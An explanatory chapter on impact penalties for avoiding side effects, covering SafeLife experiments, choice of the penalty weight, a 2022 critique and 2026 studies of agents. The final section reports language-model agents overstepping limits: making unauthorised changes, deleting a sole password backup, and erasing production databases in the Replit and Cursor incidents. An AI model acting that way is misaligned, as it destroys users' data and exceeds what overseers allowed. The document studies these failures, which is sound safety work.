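In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. In their earlier worlds, which had dozens of states, they could give each state a random auxiliary reward and learn the values state by state. SafeLife has billions of states, so they used one auxiliary reward that a neural network could learn, and split the training into two phases:

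1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and collects pictures of the board. A network learns to compress each picture into a single number, and that number becomes the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action.
2. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task reward minus the penalty, which compares each action with doing nothing for one step. The weight λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

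Nobody chose the auxiliary reward to protect green cells, and its value has no particular meaning. Turner and colleagues compared this agent with an unpenalized one on four tasks. They also trained an agent with roughly the same changed-cell penalty as in the original SafeLife experiments.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Agent with the changed-cell penalty |
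|---|---|---|---|
| Easy creation | slightly higher | 28% | less reward, similar side effects |
| Easy removal | about the same | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Creation among more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Creation with spawners | 111% | 39% | usually no reward |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because the attainable utility penalty improved both scores where the changed-cell penalty failed. Wainwright and Eckersley had found that a penalty almost always reduced performance. A penalty cannot raise the reward of an agent that already earns the maximum, but these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to steer them towards useful behaviour.

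Two further agents served as checks. The first used DQN, another standard learning algorithm, without a penalty. It eventually earned more reward than the penalized agent on easy creation but did very badly with spawners. The second skipped the compression network and used a random weighted sum of the picture as its auxiliary reward. It cut side effects by 48% with spawners but only slightly elsewhere, so how the designer generates the random reward matters.

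Surprisingly, one auxiliary reward was enough. Turner and colleagues guess that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most rewards at once, so almost any one of them reflects the loss. But agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one, the opposite of the result in the small worlds, and the researchers could not explain why.

The method also had clearer failures. It removed only a quarter of the side effects in the easy removal task, and in levels with more green cells it earned less reward and took about 780 steps per level instead of 472. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same eight levels used in training, and side effects tended to increase when they trained the agents on more levels. The benefit also varied between sets of runs on the easy creation task, where the same settings left 28% of the side effects in one set and just over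 half in another. Turner and colleagues did not try the navigation levels, where the earlier penalty had failed worst.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The usual advice is to start with a penalty weight λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Within a single training run, both groups instead raised λ gradually, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned its task learns to stand still. The low initial penalty lets the agent do a lot of damage early in training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

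Designers who lower the penalty weight λ between runs assume that the first useful behaviour to appear will be careful. As λ falls, the agent first adopts the policy that earns the most reward per unit of impact. In the widget factory, running the line slowly earned a reward of 60 with an impact of 2, or 30 per unit, while stripping the other machines earned 100 with an impact of 40, or 2.5 per unit. The slow line therefore appears first, when λ drops below 30, and the designer can stop there.

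If the machine can use the stripped parts to build more widget machines, the return from stripping the factory rises from 100 to 2,000 over the same period, or 50 per unit of impact. As soon as λ drops below 50, the agent switches from doing nothing to stripping the factory, and no value of λ makes it choose the slow line. This can't happen in the three-coin puzzle, because an agent that moves the boxes carefully already earns the maximum of 3. When reward has no upper limit, a damaging policy could always earn enough for the agent to choose it over the careful one.

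A one-time penalty that deters lasting damage in a short trial can also fail in a longer one, because the agent keeps earning reward from the damage. The SafeLife experiments hardly tested this, because both groups used a discount factor of 0.97, which makes one point per step forever worth only about 33 points.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports wider sweeps of the weight in SafeLife. It scores each agent with one formula:

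score = 75 · (reward) + 25 · (1 − steps/1000) − 200 · (side effects)

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. In the creation task with spawners, every trained agent did worse than this at every penalty weight. In the removal task, agents scored well at low weights, and the exact weight made little difference until about 0.35. Performance then dropped quickly, and side effects fell only after that, so at weights in between, the agents were both unsafe and bad at their task. On the navigation levels, the agents did not learn to prefer the robust yellow patterns at any weight.

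Turner and colleagues found a similar limit on the easy creation task. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* observes that attainable utility preservation has no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and adjusts it during use instead:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

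Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step *t*, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. The weight rises after a violation and falls slowly after safe steps. In tests on text-based adventure games, this method kept ethical violations near the chosen rates, and at the looser settings it reduced reward little or not at all.

The method needs someone to notice each violation. It controls an average rate, so it suits frequent small harms better than rare disasters. Unlimited reward is also still a problem. The weight that guarantees safety is the largest possible gain divided by the smallest penalty on a harmful action, and the proof requires this weight to be finite. The larger the weight, the more early violations the proof allows for.

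### The 2022 critique

In May 2022, Schimpf and Fluri argued that a method for avoiding side effects must meet three requirements before real-world use. They also argued that none of relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future task method meets all three.

Schimpf and Fluri first ask for guarantees that hold from the agent's initial contact with the world. All three methods have to learn values by exploring. If the agent explores in a simulator, what it learns may not carry over to reality, and if it explores in reality, nothing prevents damage while it learns. The SafeLife agent, for example, acted for 1.1 million steps before any penalty applied. They give attainable utility preservation partial credit for some mathematical results about choosing a safe level of impact.

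The method also has to work when the agent can't observe everything and small errors grow quickly. Schimpf and Fluri consider inaction rollouts impossible to compute properly under these conditions. This affects the future task method most, because it simulates the reference agent from the beginning and errors accumulate throughout. The objection applies less to attainable utility preservation as Turner and colleagues trained it, because that version compared one action with one step of inaction and used no rollouts. However, such a penalty can miss delayed effects.

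Schimpf and Fluri's last requirement, which is more controversial, is that the method allow drastic actions when necessary, such as stopping somebody else's dangerous AI. The three methods don't distinguish good drastic actions from bad ones, so they discourage both. Many designers would consider that an advantage. Turner and colleagues built attainable utility preservation partly so that an agent would not make such decisions itself, and a widget machine doesn't need to make them.

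In the comments, one reader suggested treating the restriction as a starting point that the agent could gradually unlearn. Schimpf thought it sensible to start out restrictive, but said people could instead approve high-impact actions one by one. Another reader proposed that an agent should stop and ask whenever its task conflicts with keeping its impact low. Schimpf objected that almost every decision rules out some alternative, so the agent would ask people about nearly everything, and they might not understand its plans anyway. The reader then suggested that the agent learn to predict people's answers and act alone when it was confident enough. Schimpf doubted that anyone could set a meaningful threshold, because an agent's confidence in one action depends on how many other good options it has.

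*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) is relevant to the dispute about drastic actions. It describes an agent that must reach a goal in a small grid world and can smash large water vats in its way. The impact penalty uses random auxiliary rewards and the stepwise inaction baseline, and counts only losses. In the simplest world, agents left more than 99% of the vats intact with the penalty and 4% without it.

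When a person was trapped in a vat, the penalized agents almost never broke it to free them. Penalized agents that were also rewarded for improving the other person's situation rescued them in over 99% of episodes and still avoided breaking vats needlessly. These agents estimated the other person's situation using the values they had learned for themselves. This works partly because the agent can get trapped in a vat too, and so learns how much being trapped lowers its own reward. The task ends at a goal, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty and the added reward would balance against task reward that keeps accumulating.

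### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

Language-model agents, which act by running commands and using other software, work in far more complex environments than SafeLife. In 2026, several groups measured how often these agents make changes that nobody asked for. Most compared the agent's actions with a list of what the user had authorised.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, and specified which changes each request allowed. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked which email or meeting the user meant. Without those tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. In a follow-up, telling three of the models to confirm changes first reduced violations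 by 52% to 71%, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that the wording of such tests affects how often agents overstep. In one scenario, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only backup of a set of passwords, and several agents deleted both. In a set of paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never exceeded its permission when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it did so in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed that text. The software around the model had an even larger effect. The same model overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a program that tends to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7% of runs in more permissive programs.

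*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports higher figures for the worst cases, where agents made unintended changes to code in up to 59% of coding tasks and changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless request but causes damage along the way, and warns that the success may keep the user from noticing the damage.

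With a list of permitted changes, an evaluator doesn't have to work out what would have happened without the agent. This is reasonable in a simulated office where only the agent changes anything, because the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical. If colleagues were also editing a shared calendar, the evaluator would have to separate their changes from the agent's. Someone also has to write the list for every task, which is feasible for 201 tasks but not for everything an agent might do over several months.

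Agents have also caused harm outside such test environments while carrying out ordinary tasks. Qu and colleagues cite two cases. In 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. During a migration in 2026, an agent from the coding tool Cursor erased the live PocketOS database and the backup stored on the same volume.

One of the 2026 measurements does use a counterfactual. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches, or sets of changes to a program, by 18 models. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On the benchmark that supplied most of the patches, an average of 11% of an agent's blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% for human developers on the same tasks.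 The ranking reversed when they added checks of how the program behaved, with the agents doing worse than the developers by 4.5 percentage points.

Of the unneeded code blocks that were checked, 89% changed what the program did. The unneeded code was also hard to remove afterwards. An automatic procedure that relied only on tests the agent could see removed 67% of it, but more than half of the code the procedure removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

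Goel and colleagues' comparison differs from all three baselines for impact penalties. It removes one of the agent's changes and keeps the rest, which directly tests whether the task required that change. An inaction baseline measures how much the agent changed, whether or not the task required it. Removing one block at a time can still miss a pair of changes that could be removed together but not separately.

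*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to a stepwise inaction baseline, but it is a theoretical proposal for pricing an agent's risks, not a measurement. Under its definition, an action has side effects if, compared with a "null" action, it changes the probabilities of what happens next to things like bank ledgers, databases or legal commitments, and the agent can't reverse the change quickly and cheaply. A contract fixes the null action in advance so nobody can pick a convenient one after seeing the price.

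The removal test only works if the agent can either pass or fail its task. For example, a program still passes its tests after an unneeded block is removed. To apply the test to a widget machine, the designer must first set a required return that counts as passing.
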